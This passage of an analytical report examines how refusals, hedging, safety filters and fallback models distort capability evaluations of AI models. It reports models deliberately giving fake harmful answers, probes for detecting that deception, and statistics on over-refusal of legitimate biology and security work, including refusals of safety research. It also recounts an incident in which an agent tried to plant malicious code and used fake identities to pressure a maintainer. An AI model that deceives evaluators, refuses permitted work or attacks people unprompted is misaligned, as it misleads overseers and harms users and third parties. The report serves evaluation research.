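Neither experiment shows how often models do this unprompted. The first suggested the dishonest option to the model and gave an example, and the second told the model to be dishonest. *AI Safety at the Frontier* raises this objection and calls the evidence inconclusive on whether the behaviour is already a problem in practice. Panfilov and colleagues maintain that it already affects safety evaluations, and their results do show that the graders would miss it if it occurred.

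Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, tested graders that check facts on 154 answers from the same study, all from models that had chosen to be dishonest. They also ran five existing types of grader on these answers. StrongREJECT passed 95.5% as successful harmful answers. A plain language-model judge passed 57.8%, and 57.1% when given web search. The team's own grader, which splits an answer into steps, looks up each one and checks their order, still passed 42.2%. Wu and colleagues did not verify each answer independently, so some of the 154 may have been accurate.

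Better fact-checking stops an evaluator from counting a fake answer as real help for an attacker. But the fake answer then gets a failing grade, and an evaluator who concludes that the model can't do the task may be wrong, because the model may know the right answer.

To detect the intention itself, Panfilov and colleagues trained probes on a model's internal activity while it followed instructions to be honest or dishonest about the same facts. On three open models with about 32 billion parameters each, the probes flagged at least 99.6% of the fake ClearHarm answers and at most 4.8% of answers to ordinary requests, according to Paper Notes.

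That comparison is easier than the one an evaluator needs, because the two sets of answers differ in topic as well as honesty. A stricter test used EvilMath, Nikolić and colleagues' set of harmful-sounding mathematics problems with known answers. F1 penalises both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. The probes' F1 scores were above 0.75 for the larger models, but they failed on small models and their average was only about 0.49. GPT-5 did about as well (0.47) by reading the models' written reasoning.

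The researchers also changed the models' internal activity along the direction the probe had found. This lowered the share of wrong answers on EvilMath from about 52% to 5% or raised it to 96%, which is good evidence that what the probe found influences the behaviour.

Probes need access to a model's internals, so outside evaluators can use them only on open models or with the developer's help. They may also fail on other kinds of holding back. The LessWrong post *Cross Dataset Transfer Evaluation of Deception Probes* trained probes on role-play dialogues and tested them on sandbagging. In all five models, the probes tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than sandbagged ones. Probes trained and tested on the sandbagging data were almost perfect. The difference in format may explain the failure, since the role-play data consisted of free conversation and the sandbagging data of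 multiple-choice answers.

### Failures that look like refusals

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake and treat a failed answer as a refusal. This makes a weak model look cautious. It can also make the model look more capable than it is, because a model that refuses a task might have been able to do it.

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, looked for this mistake in a study of agents that read web pages. Each agent received a harmful request in English and the address of a page that would directly help with it. In one part of the study, the page was in another language and the agent had to answer in that language. GPT-4o then labelled each answer as harmful or not.

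A low rate of harmful answers does not necessarily mean that a model is refusing. The researchers had a language model examine 200 of the Chinese and Hindi answers counted as non-harmful, from four small models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. It classed 40.0% as genuine refusals and 51.5% as either *language deflections*, in which the model declined because of difficulty with the language, or failures to produce a usable answer. It judged the remaining 8.5% to be at least partly harmful.

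The 51.5% share of deflections and failures includes generic answers that a user couldn't act on. A model might write one because it can't do better or because it is withholding help. Without these answers, the share falls to 34.5%. The 17-point difference measures how often the text alone doesn't show which reason applies. No human checked the classifications, so the exact shares are uncertain.

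The pattern was stronger in Igbo and Swahili, where only 17.9% of the small models' non-harmful answers were refusals. Among larger models, refusals were the biggest category in all four languages, at 70.4% to 90.9%. A non-harmful answer is therefore a much better sign of refusal in a strong model than in a weak one.

A separate test supports the explanation that the small models were failing. Nawal and colleagues translated the requests and asked the models to state, in English, the user's goal. The small models identified 99.2% of the goals when the request was in English, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% when it was in Igbo, Swahili, Lao or Haitian Creole. In the main experiment, their rate of harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in the four other languages. The estimated share of failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, while refusals stayed near 25%.

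Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could also check whether a model can restate the task correctly. If it can't, it more likely failed because it misunderstood the task than because it was unwilling to do it.

### A coding scheme for transcripts

Evaluators can keep these cases apart by giving every transcript one of five codes.

| Code | When to use it | What it tells an evaluator about capability |
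|---|---|---|
| Refused | The model declines and provides nothing useful for the task. | Almost nothing |
| Hedged | The model works on the task but leaves out or blurs content that the task needs. | It can do at least the part it completed |
| Substituted | The model does a different, usually safer, task. | Almost nothing about the original task |
| Attempted and failed | The model appears to try the whole task, but the result is wrong or unusable. | Some evidence of inability |
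| Attempted and succeeded | The result passes a check of whether it is correct. | It can do this task |

Published studies offer rules for some borderline cases. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) treats a disclaimer followed by the requested content as compliance, and a string of caveats with no content as a refusal. It marks a request for clarification as ambiguous. In a test, the evaluator can answer the model's question and let it continue. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, counts an empty answer as a refusal if the model declined in its written reasoning. Otherwise, an empty or garbled answer belongs under "attempted and failed". A block by a separate filter needs its own label, because the model may never have received the question.

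A deliberately wrong answer is also coded as "attempted and failed" unless there is other evidence that it was deliberate. The evaluator should flag the answer if the model's reasoning includes a plan to mislead, if a probe detects dishonesty, or if the model gets the same step right in the benign analogue. The evaluator should code helpful-only models' answers the same way, since those models can hesitate too.

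How an evaluator codes the responses affects both the attempt rate and the score. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 hazardous tasks, hedges on 15, substitutes 10, fails 20 and succeeds on 25. If the evaluator excludes only refusals, the attempt rate is 70% and the score when attempted is 25 ÷ 70, or 36%. If the evaluator also excludes the hedged and substituted answers, the score is 25 ÷ 45, or 56%. The higher figure isn't necessarily the better estimate of capability, because the model may have hedged on the tasks it found hardest.

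Existing schemes classify answers differently, so their refusal rates are hard to compare. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), which tests models in English and Somali, counts partial help as compliance and redirection as refusal. *Blind Refusal* (2026) separates outright refusals from deflections, which it defines as "substantial content that does not actually help". *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology prompts, reports hedged and redirected answers separately from its refusal rate, but that rate includes non-responsive answers.

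### How reliably people and models apply the codes

Graders agree well on whether an answer is a refusal. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), two of the researchers independently coded 100 responses and agreed on the main label every time. A language-model judge matched the final human labels on 95% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.857 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance and has a maximum of 1).

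Agreement is lower on harder samples. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a check on 100 responses, most of them chosen because a model judge was likely to get them wrong. Two model judges gave the same verdict on 89 of these, and one of the researchers agreed with that verdict on 81 of the 89 (91.0%). In seven of the eight disagreements, the judges' verdict was refusal or partial refusal and the researcher's was compliance. A refusal rate from such judges would therefore be slightly too high.

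*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares three human annotators with a trained classifier and a search for typical refusal phrases. The classifier agreed with the humans about as well as they agreed with one another, while the phrase search did consistently worse. The humans disagreed mostly about partial compliance, such as an answer that admits a limitation and then helps a little.

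Bin Safi's study shows that graders can handle this middle ground badly. Eight language models labelled the same 900 responses to disguised harmful requests as refusal, evasion, compliance or gibberish. The share they labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%. Llama-3.1-8B never used the compliance label on a second set of 900 responses, which came from a different model. It still agreed with a stronger reference grader on 78.0% of that set, because most of the responses were clear refusals.

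The small graders' main error was labeling compliant answers as evasion. The instructions described evasion partly by its style, such as fiction or an educational overview, and many of the disguised requests produced harmful answers in those same styles. Graders could have the same problem telling "hedged" from "attempted" in the five-code scheme. Bin Safi recommends publishing how often each grader used each label, which makes an unused label obvious and takes no extra work.

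People also found the middle categories difficult. Pairs of human annotators using a six-way scheme agreed on 85.0% of one sample and 78.9% of another. When the reference grader labeled an answer evasive, humans agreed less than half the time. They also found more compliance overall, at 27.1% against the grader's 16.5% on the first set.

Graders agree more often when they have clear rules for borderline cases. They often disagreed about answers that gave protective advice instead of the harmful help requested, such as explaining how to keep card data safe when the user had asked how to steal it. Bin Safi ruled that these were evasions, not refusals. Agreement among three graders on the contested answers then rose from 49% to 74%. The measured share of non-refusals also rose by 8.9 percentage points, although the responses hadn't changed. Evaluators should therefore write such rules before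 they see the results and apply them equally to the hazardous tasks and their benign analogues.

Model graders can refuse as well. In *SomaliBench Eval*, the model judge declined to grade 34 of 800 responses (4.25%), and a native speaker had to label them by hand. Recording these cases as refusals by the tested model would misattribute the grader's behaviour to that model, while dropping them could remove some of the most harmful answers from the test.

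## When are harmless tasks refused more than dangerous ones?

In most of the experiments so far, models refused dangerous tasks more often than harmless ones. The order can reverse when the harmless task contains alarming words and the dangerous one does not. For example, a model might refuse to help design an antivenom because the request names a toxin, but explain how to produce a toxin because the request mentions only a data file.

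An evaluator who relies on the harmless tasks would then underestimate what the model can do. Suppose a model can do 80% of both sets of tasks, but refuses 40% of the harmless ones and 10% of the dangerous ones. If refusals count as failures, it scores 48% on the harmless set (60% × 80%) and 72% on the dangerous set (90% × 80%).

### Hazards hidden in a file

In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to two kinds of biological research task. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research and often contain words such as "pathogen" or "immune evasion". The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional scenarios with a hazard hidden in them, usually in an attached file.

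In one Red-Team task, the user asks how to produce and purify the protein in an attached file. The user doesn't mention that the protein is a toxin, so the agent has to work that out from the sequence. In one Routine task, the user names a cobra toxin and asks the agent to design small proteins that bind to it, as researchers do when they develop antivenom.

The team ran ten models in 16 configurations, each pairing a model with particular scaffolding. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the Red-Team tasks. Nearly every configuration refused the Routine tasks more often.

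Most of these refusals came from the provider's filter rather than the model. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the Routine tasks and the model declined 4%. A filter that reacts to the words of a request would produce this pattern, because it would stop the antivenom task and miss the toxin in the file.

Configurations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks, with a correlation of 0.91. Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that the wording of the request triggers both kinds of refusal. But differences in general strictness would produce the same correlation, since a developer with a low threshold for blocking will block more of both. The 16 configurations also share models and filters, so they are not independent evidence. The higher refusal rate on the less dangerous tasks is better evidence that wording matters.

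Even so, the test shows that the reversal can happen but doesn't measure how common it is. The experts who wrote the Red-Team tasks avoided obvious warning words. The two sets are also not matched pairs, and the Routine tasks are legitimate research but not perfectly safe, so a cautious developer might want its model to refuse some of them.

In a second version of the test, the agents judged whether each task should be accepted instead of doing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok models correctly rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the Red-Team tasks, up from 13% when they were given the work to do. But one GPT-5.5 configuration also rejected 20% of the Routine tasks, up from 4%. Asking the model to look for danger seems to have made it find more in both sets. These figures are preliminary because the filters blocked so many requests that few judgements remained.

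Models sometimes refuse a task even when its purpose is hidden. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks relevant to biosecurity, including one about evading the safety screening of DNA orders. The researchers worded this task to conceal the malicious intent, but Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused it every time. The models may have recognised the task from its description, whereas in *BioSecBench-Refusal* they often had to analyse a file to find the hazard.

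### The same request about different proteins

A fairer comparison keeps the request the same and changes only its subject. *RefusalBench*, the biology test mentioned earlier, does this with 141 prompts in 47 groups of three. (An unrelated benchmark of the same name tests whether models decline to answer when the documents they are given are flawed.)

In one group, each prompt asks for a plan to design a protein that binds tightly to a target. The target is a human protein in the benign version, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium in the borderline version, and a bacterial toxin in the dual-use version. The researchers gave every prompt to each of 19 models five times. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi K2.6. These rates use one of the paper's definitions of refusal, which counts both outright refusals and answers that redirect the user to something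 else.

Some reversals appear even in these matched prompts. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of the benign prompts, which involved human proteins, and 51.9% of the borderline ones, which involved proteins from dangerous pathogens.

The type of work also affected refusals when the subject was harmless. The four Anthropic models refused 10.1% of requests to predict the structure of a human protein, but 83.6% of requests to design a human enzyme. GPT-5.5 instead refused requests to write data-analysis scripts most often. Across all three risk levels, it refused 97% of those requests and 57% of requests to predict structures. A scripting task might therefore be a usable benign analogue for one model and a poor one for another.

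### Youden's J

To measure how well a model tells dangerous requests from harmless ones, *RefusalBench* uses *Youden's J*, a statistic from medical testing:

J = refusal rate on dangerous prompts − refusal rate on harmless prompts

J is 1 for a model that refuses every dangerous prompt and no harmless ones, 0 for a model that refuses both equally often, and negative for a model that refuses harmless prompts more often. Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and 3.0% of the benign ones, so its J is 0.817 − 0.030 = 0.787.

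| Model | All prompts refused | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 94.6% | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.038 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.9% | 76.6% | 100.0% | 0.234 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 100.0% | 0.667 |
| GPT-5.5 | 65.8% | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.298 |
| Grok 4.20 | 46.3% | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.787 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.8% | 3.8% | 17.0% | 0.132 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% | −0.004 |

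Kimi K2.6 had the highest refusal rate of the 19 models, but it refused both kinds of prompt at nearly the same rate. Grok 4.20 had the seventh-highest refusal rate and the highest J. Claude Opus 4.7 refused more than Opus 4.6, but its J was much lower. Opus 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the extra refusals were mostly of benign ones. DeepSeek R1 refused almost nothing, so its negative J is too small to matter.

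J also depends on which prompts count as dangerous. The researchers wrote 15 more prompts that any cautious model should refuse. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96.0% of these, and using them as the dangerous prompts would raise its J from 0.132 to 0.922. The *RefusalBench* website uses this version of J, so it gives Grok 4.20 a score of 0.97.

It is also debatable whether models should refuse all the dual-use prompts. A protein that binds to a toxin could be the basis of a treatment, and *BioSecBench-Refusal* classes the very similar request about cobra toxin as legitimate research. If models should help with such requests, a high J partly reflects over-refusal.

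J equals the difference between the attempt rates on the two sets of prompts. Grok 4.20 attempted 97.0% of the benign prompts and 18.3% of the dual-use ones. A gap this large is a good sign in a safeguard, but in a capability test, refusals would push the scores on a benign analogue and a hazardous task far apart. A J near zero avoids that problem, although a model like Kimi K2.6 gives few answers to grade in either set.

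### Models that hedge but help

In *RefusalBench*, nine of the 18 leading models refused fewer than half of the dual-use prompts but gave partial, hedged help on at least 10% of them. The count leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which the researchers included as a weaker comparison. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 17.0% of these prompts, but it partly answered 64.3% and fully answered 16.2%.

Safety was the stated reason for hedging in only about a third of the partial answers from these nine models, so some of the others may reflect gaps in knowledge.

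Models also hedged without refusing outright more often on benign prompts (18.0% of responses across all 19 models) than on dual-use prompts (13.5%), probably because they switched from hedging to refusal as the risk rose. A harmless set can therefore have a higher attempt rate than a dangerous one and still contain more partial answers.

### Harmless questions close to dangerous topics

In *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested where harmless questions start to trigger refusals by giving 52 models 542 prompts written by experts. Models should refuse 398 of these when they come from the general public and answer the other 144. Of the 144 harmless prompts, 60 are close to the boundary of risk, on topics such as epidemiology, virus life cycles and the history of biological weapons. The other 84 cover ordinary biology, with a few on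 parasites.

Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 refused the most, and the table shows which questions they refused in at least seven of ten tries.

| Model | Refused, of 60 questions near the boundary | Refused, of 84 other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 (38%) | 10 (12%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 21 (35%) | 7 (8%) |

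SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes these refusals as errors of judgement near the boundary of what is risky, rather than blanket refusals. That fits most of the data, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 also refused three of the six questions on protein engineering, which is not one of the boundary topics.

The same models answered some of the most dangerous prompts. Of the 52 models, 36 answered all 12 prompts on one high-risk topic, whose name the researchers withhold for safety. Claude Opus 4.7 answered nine of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered six. Yet Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused five of the six harmless questions about how pathogens evolve.

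This reversal does not appear in the overall averages, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the dangerous prompts and less than a quarter of the harmless ones. An evaluator who picked a harmless question from one narrow topic and a dangerous one from another could still find that the model refused the harmless one more often.

### When a good reason makes refusal more likely

Evaluators often explain in the prompt why they are asking. This can make a harmless task harder to get answered.

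Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, studied 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024, all now superseded, refused 12.2% of the prompts. The refusal rate reached 43.8% for system hardening, which means making a computer harder to break into, and 34.3% for analysing malicious software. The models refused no requests to analyse logs, a task that seldom involves the language of attacks.

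Some students said they had permission, for instance by writing that they were on the defending team. The models refused 21.8% of the prompts with such statements and 11.6% of those without. When the researchers removed the statements, refusals on the same tasks fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a claim of permission may mark a request as sensitive, or resemble the false claims used in jailbreaks.

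The rewriting experiment is stronger evidence than the first comparison, in which students may have mentioned permission mainly when asking for riskier things. But the researchers seem to have rewritten only the prompts that a model had refused. Models do not always respond the same way twice, so some of those prompts might have succeeded on a second try without any change. The sample is also small. The published rates imply that only a hundred or so prompts mentioned permission, so the drop may amount to about ten refusals.

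Attack terms such as "exploit" and "payload" had a larger effect on refusals. The models refused 30.5% of the prompts that contained them and 11.2% of the others, a ratio of 2.72. They refused 50.0% of the prompts that contained both an attack term and a claim of permission.

In *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, a post about the study, Campbell (2026) attributes the pattern largely to surface-level wording. The paper's own analysis complicates this explanation. The researchers trained classifiers to predict which prompts a model would refuse, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier given only whether a prompt contained attack terms or claims of permission scored 0.572, while one given a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning scored 0.827.

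The published rates imply that attack terms were also rare, appearing in only about one prompt in twenty, so they can't explain most of the refusals. The models seem to have reacted to how closely the whole request resembled a harmful one. They may therefore still refuse a harmless task after an evaluator deletes forbidden words from it.

Newer models can react the same way to a good reason. *RefusalBench* repeated part of its test with an added instruction that the user was a qualified researcher doing approved work. Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals of benign prompts rose from 41.7% to 61.7%. A different instruction, which told the model to refuse when in doubt, left the rate at 41.7%. Each figure is based on only 12 prompts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Two of the five models tested never refused any prompt when told that the user was a qualified researcher, so the effect was not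 universal.

An informal experiment, *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more*, found a similar effect with a single phrase. The author asked four models to rewrite 100 harmful queries as safe ones of the same length and technical level, and ran the test three times. Adding "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash did not refuse but gave worse or incomplete answers, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did the task. The requested output was harmless, but the prompts still contained the original harmful queries. The phrase may have drawn the models' attention to them.

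Models can also refuse when the task itself is safety research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models working as coding assistants would sabotage such research. The researchers confirmed no cases of sabotage, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Claude Opus 4.5 often refused to take part in the research.

### Harm that nobody requested

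A refusal is a response to a request, so it offers little protection when an agent does something harmful that nobody asked for.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity test with the models' safety filters turned off. The institute's incident paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), reports 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts. In the most serious case, according to Out-Law, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who rejected the code.

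The institute said in a statement, reported by Out-Law, that it had never before seen such severe unprompted deception of a real person. A later AISI post, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), examines why the model, Claude Mythos 5, pursued the attack.

The attack was probably a way to complete the assigned challenge. The model may have been able to recognise it as harmful, but no prompt had asked for it, so the model had no request to refuse. A model could therefore decline a harmless question that mentions an attack and still carry out a real attack that no prompt mentions.

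### Separating the words from the hazard

Vocabulary can affect refusals more than the hazard does, so evaluators need to vary the two separately, which they can do by writing four versions of a task. The refusal rates below are invented.

| | Plain wording | Alarming wording |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 5% refused | 45% refused |
| Hazardous task | 15% refused | 60% refused |

In this example, alarming wording adds 40 points to the refusal rate on the harmless task and 45 on the hazardous one, while the hazard itself adds only 10 or 15. An evaluator who used just two of the four versions could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. If the harmless task were worded plainly and the hazardous one alarmingly, the refusal rates (5% and 60%) would suggest that the model is very good at recognising danger. Swapping the wording would give rates of 45% and 15%, which would suggest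 that the model judges the harmless task to be the more dangerous one.

This may be why the two biology benchmarks seem to disagree. *BioSecBench-Refusal* compares legitimate tasks that sound alarming with dangerous ones that sound ordinary. In *RefusalBench*, the wording tends to become more alarming as the risk rises. The dual-use prompt in the example above describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for a tightly controlled pathogen or toxin. *RefusalBench* acknowledges that it did not test the effect of individual keywords, so it cannot fully rule out that models were reacting to them.

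If an evaluator adds a statement of purpose, such as "for safety research", to only one version of a task, the two versions differ in framing as well as content. Using the same statement in both is better, but it may still affect them differently. In *RefusalBench*, vouching for the user raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusals only on the benign prompts, because the model already refused all the others. Running both versions with and without the statement would reveal such a difference.

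Evaluators should also run both versions at about the same time. Marshall and colleagues tested four models in May 2026 and again in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusals of dangerous prompts rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while GPT-5.5's fell from 67.2% to 52.3%. Their answers to harmless questions changed by no more than about two percentage points. An evaluator who ran the harmless version in May and the hazardous one in July could therefore mistake a change in the safeguards for a difference between the tasks.

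## What is being measured when a filter blocks the question or another model answers it?

Most of the refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal* came from filters rather than models. When a filter blocks a task at the outset, the test measures neither the model's ability to do the task nor its willingness. If the system falls back to another model, a score published under the first model's name may include the second model's answers.

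### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* is a guide for developers who use its models through an application programming interface (API), the channel by which one program sends requests to another. It describes these steps:

1. A safety classifier flags the request, either before the model has written anything or partway through its answer.
2. The API returns a normal response, not an error. One field marks it as a refusal, and another usually names the policy area, such as cybersecurity or biology.
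3. If the developer has switched on fallback, the API sends the same request to another model. Otherwise the refusal stands.
4. The final response names the model that answered, and a marker shows where one model took over from the other.
5. For about an hour, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model. These turns carry no marker, because no model declined them.

The last step matters most for agents, because a single flag early in a long task can switch the rest of the work to the weaker model. An evaluator who counts only the markers will miss most of the work that model did, but the name of the answering model and the usage record still show it.

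Anthropic's own apps switch models automatically. According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the answers from the coding agent Claude Code did not show the switch. It appeared only as its own entry in the logs, which evaluators had to search to find out which model had done each task.

A refusal by the model itself gives evaluators more evidence than a filter's block, because the model has read the task and written a reply that they can code as a refusal, a hedge or a substitution. If a filter steps in before any output, there is no reply to code. If it steps in partway through, the model had already started work, so it was probably willing to do the task. Evaluators should therefore count the blocks and record when each one happened.

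Some blocks are unrelated to whether the task is dangerous. Anthropic's classifiers also flag prompts that ask a model to write out its internal reasoning, for example in a "reasoning" field it must fill in before answering. An evaluator who adds such an instruction could get a harmless task blocked. Another category covers help with building competing AI models, which could affect tests of AI research skills.

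UK AISI's guide *Fallbacks* warns that the institute's testing program, Inspect, normally scores a refused task as zero, which makes the refusal "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Evaluators can change a setting so that Inspect reports an error instead.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both models have the same *weights* (the numbers a model learns in training). Fable 5 was available to everyone. Its classifiers flagged requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, the copying of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Flagged requests in the apps went to Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. Mythos 5 was available only to a small group of approved organisations, with some of these safeguards lifted.

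Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so comparing them shows how much a filter alone can change a score. Anthropic tested Fable 5 on offensive cybersecurity in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them to another model, and Fable 5 made no progress. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as having the strongest cybersecurity capabilities of any model in the world at the time. Fable 5's result therefore measures the classifiers that filter requests, and Anthropic presented it that way.

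With fallback to another model switched on, the same filter would have led to a respectable score instead of zero. Fable 5's classifiers blocked the tasks in ProgramBench, a programming test. A chart in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* gives a fallback rate of 100%, so any "Fable 5" score on that test would be a score for Opus 4.8. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Opus 4.8 scored 79% to 88% on ProgramBench and Mythos 5 scored 84% to 93%.

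Anthropic said that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but that average covers ordinary use. The rate should be much higher in tests of dangerous capabilities, because hazardous tasks and their harmless analogues are concentrated in the subjects the classifiers screen for. Vals AI, a company that tests models on professional work, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

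### Three scoring rules

An evaluator with a log of which model did each task can score it in three ways.

| Scoring rule | Question it answers | Problem as a measure of capability |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals as zero | How often does the released model itself get the task right? | It treats a block as a lack of skill. |
| Fallback included | How well does the whole product do the task for a user? | It mixes the skills of two models. |
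| Untouched tasks only | How well does the model do on tasks the filter lets through? | The filter chooses the tasks. |

A little algebra connects them. Let *d* be the share of tasks that the filter diverts, *u* the model's score on the untouched tasks, and *f* the fallback model's score on the diverted ones:

refusals as zero = (1 − *d*) × *u*

fallback included = (1 − *d*) × *u* + *d* × *f*

untouched tasks only = *u*

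The difference between the top two is *d* × *f*, the share of all tasks that the fallback model got right. Readers can use this difference to work out how much of a published score came from the weaker model.

The clearest case is Vals AI's test of Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when fallback answers from Opus 4.8 were included, the second-best result of any model. When refusals counted as failures, it scored 55.56% and came 94th. The 37.6-point difference means that Opus 4.8 supplied about two in five of the correct answers in the higher score.

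The two figures also imply that Fable 5 correctly answered between 89% and 100% of the questions the filter didn't divert. The filter must have diverted at least 37.6% of all questions, because Opus 4.8 got that many right, and at most 44.4%, because Fable 5 answered the other 55.6% correctly itself.

On the Vals Index, a composite of economically useful tasks, the same rule change lowered Fable 5's score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The classifiers rarely fire on most of that work. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) names four tests on which fallback mainly mattered: GPQA, two other broad tests of academic knowledge, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests work at a computer's command line. A small effect on an overall index therefore doesn't show that the effect on a test in a sensitive subject is also small.

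The next table applies all three rules to two tests of Fable 5 and two of its successor, Fable 5.1. The ranges and the untouched scores for Fable 5.1 are calculated from published figures.

| Test | Refusals as zero | Fallback included | Untouched tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (Fable 5) | 55.6% | 93.2% | 89% to 100% |
| Agents' Last Exam (Fable 5) | 15% to 19% | 22.0% | 22.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (Fable 5.1) | 79.0% | 85.0% | 86.5% |
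| SRE Bench (Fable 5.1) | 10.7% | 22.9% | 41.8% |

With fallback included, the GPQA score is close to the model's true capability. Mythos 5, which has the same weights, scored about 94%, by Mowshowitz's account. But the scores are close because the test is nearly saturated. The fallback model, Opus 4.8, got at least 85% of the diverted questions right, so it hardly mattered which model answered them.

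SRE Bench tests site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that a fallback model helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The percentages imply that 32 of those 195 succeeded (16%), compared with 28 of the 67 that Fable 5.1 did alone (42%). The score for the same run is 11% if tasks with fallback help count as failures, 23% if their successes count, and 42% if they are excluded.

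Artificial Analysis (2026), another independent tester, published only scores that include fallback. Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of the tasks in the tester's Intelligence Index, mostly on science questions. It did so on 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and on 2% of a separate test of office work. Fable 5 scored 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, more than seven points ahead of Opus 4.8. If Opus 4.8 did about as well on the diverted questions as on the rest, it contributed roughly 4 of the 53 points, and Fable 5 would still have been ahead with every refusal scored as zero.

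If the filter catches every hazardous task, none of the three rules can recover the model's skill. They would give zero, the fallback model's score, and no score. Fallback also distorts the comparison with a harmless version of the task. Suppose the reported scores for Fable 5 are 80% on the harmless version and 65% on the hazardous one. If the filter diverted only the hazardous version to Opus 4.8, the 15-point gap may just be the difference between the two models.

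### Why the untouched tasks are a biased sample

Leaving out the diverted tasks ensures that every remaining answer comes from the right model, but it skews the results because the filter doesn't pick tasks at random. LatchBio, a company that makes software for biologists, ran Fable 5.1 on its benchmarks in 10,552 attempts. The model almost never got through tasks on pathogen biology, such as how viruses escape immunity. It had no refusals on tasks about model organisms such as zebrafish and mice, and few on writing data-processing scripts. On one benchmark it answered 7 of 100 tasks. A score on those seven would describe only the biology that the filter allows, which is the least relevant to a dangerous-capability evaluation.

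Long tasks also have more chances to set off the filter. If each step carried a 1% risk of a flag, a 10-step task would avoid one 90% of the time and a 100-step task only 37% of the time. In LatchBio's tests, Fable 5.1 completed none of the long tasks without a refusal. Outside the biosecurity benchmarks, most blocks came after the model had started its analysis, and the typical blocked attempt had already run four commands. A model that gives up early may be more likely to avoid a flag than one that reaches the sensitive part of the work.

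The scaffolding a model works through also affects which tasks are left to grade. On one of LatchBio's benchmarks, Fable 5.1 refused 49.3% of the time when it worked through a program called Pi and 16.8% when it worked through Claude Code. Claude Opus 5, however, generally refused more often through Claude Code than through Pi. So two evaluators who both report only untouched tasks could be grading different sets of tasks from the same benchmark.

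One way to check for this bias is to score other models on only the tasks where the filter did not intervene. Agents' Last Exam, a test of long computer tasks, reports such a check. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone and 17.6% of those on which its safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5, which had no such diversions, scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 did alone and 24.0% on all tasks, so the diverted tasks were no harder than the rest for GPT-5.5. The lower pass rate on them is therefore more likely due to Opus 4.8 being a weaker model than to the tasks being harder.

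However, the share of diverted tasks on that test is uncertain. Fable 5's overall pass rate of 22.0% implies that the safeguards diverted about 15% of tasks, but *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives a refusal rate of about 35%, which would have lowered the overall pass rate to 21.0%. The two figures may measure different things. The table's range for refusals as zero covers both. A single comparison model is not enough to fully analyze the statistics of selected tasks.

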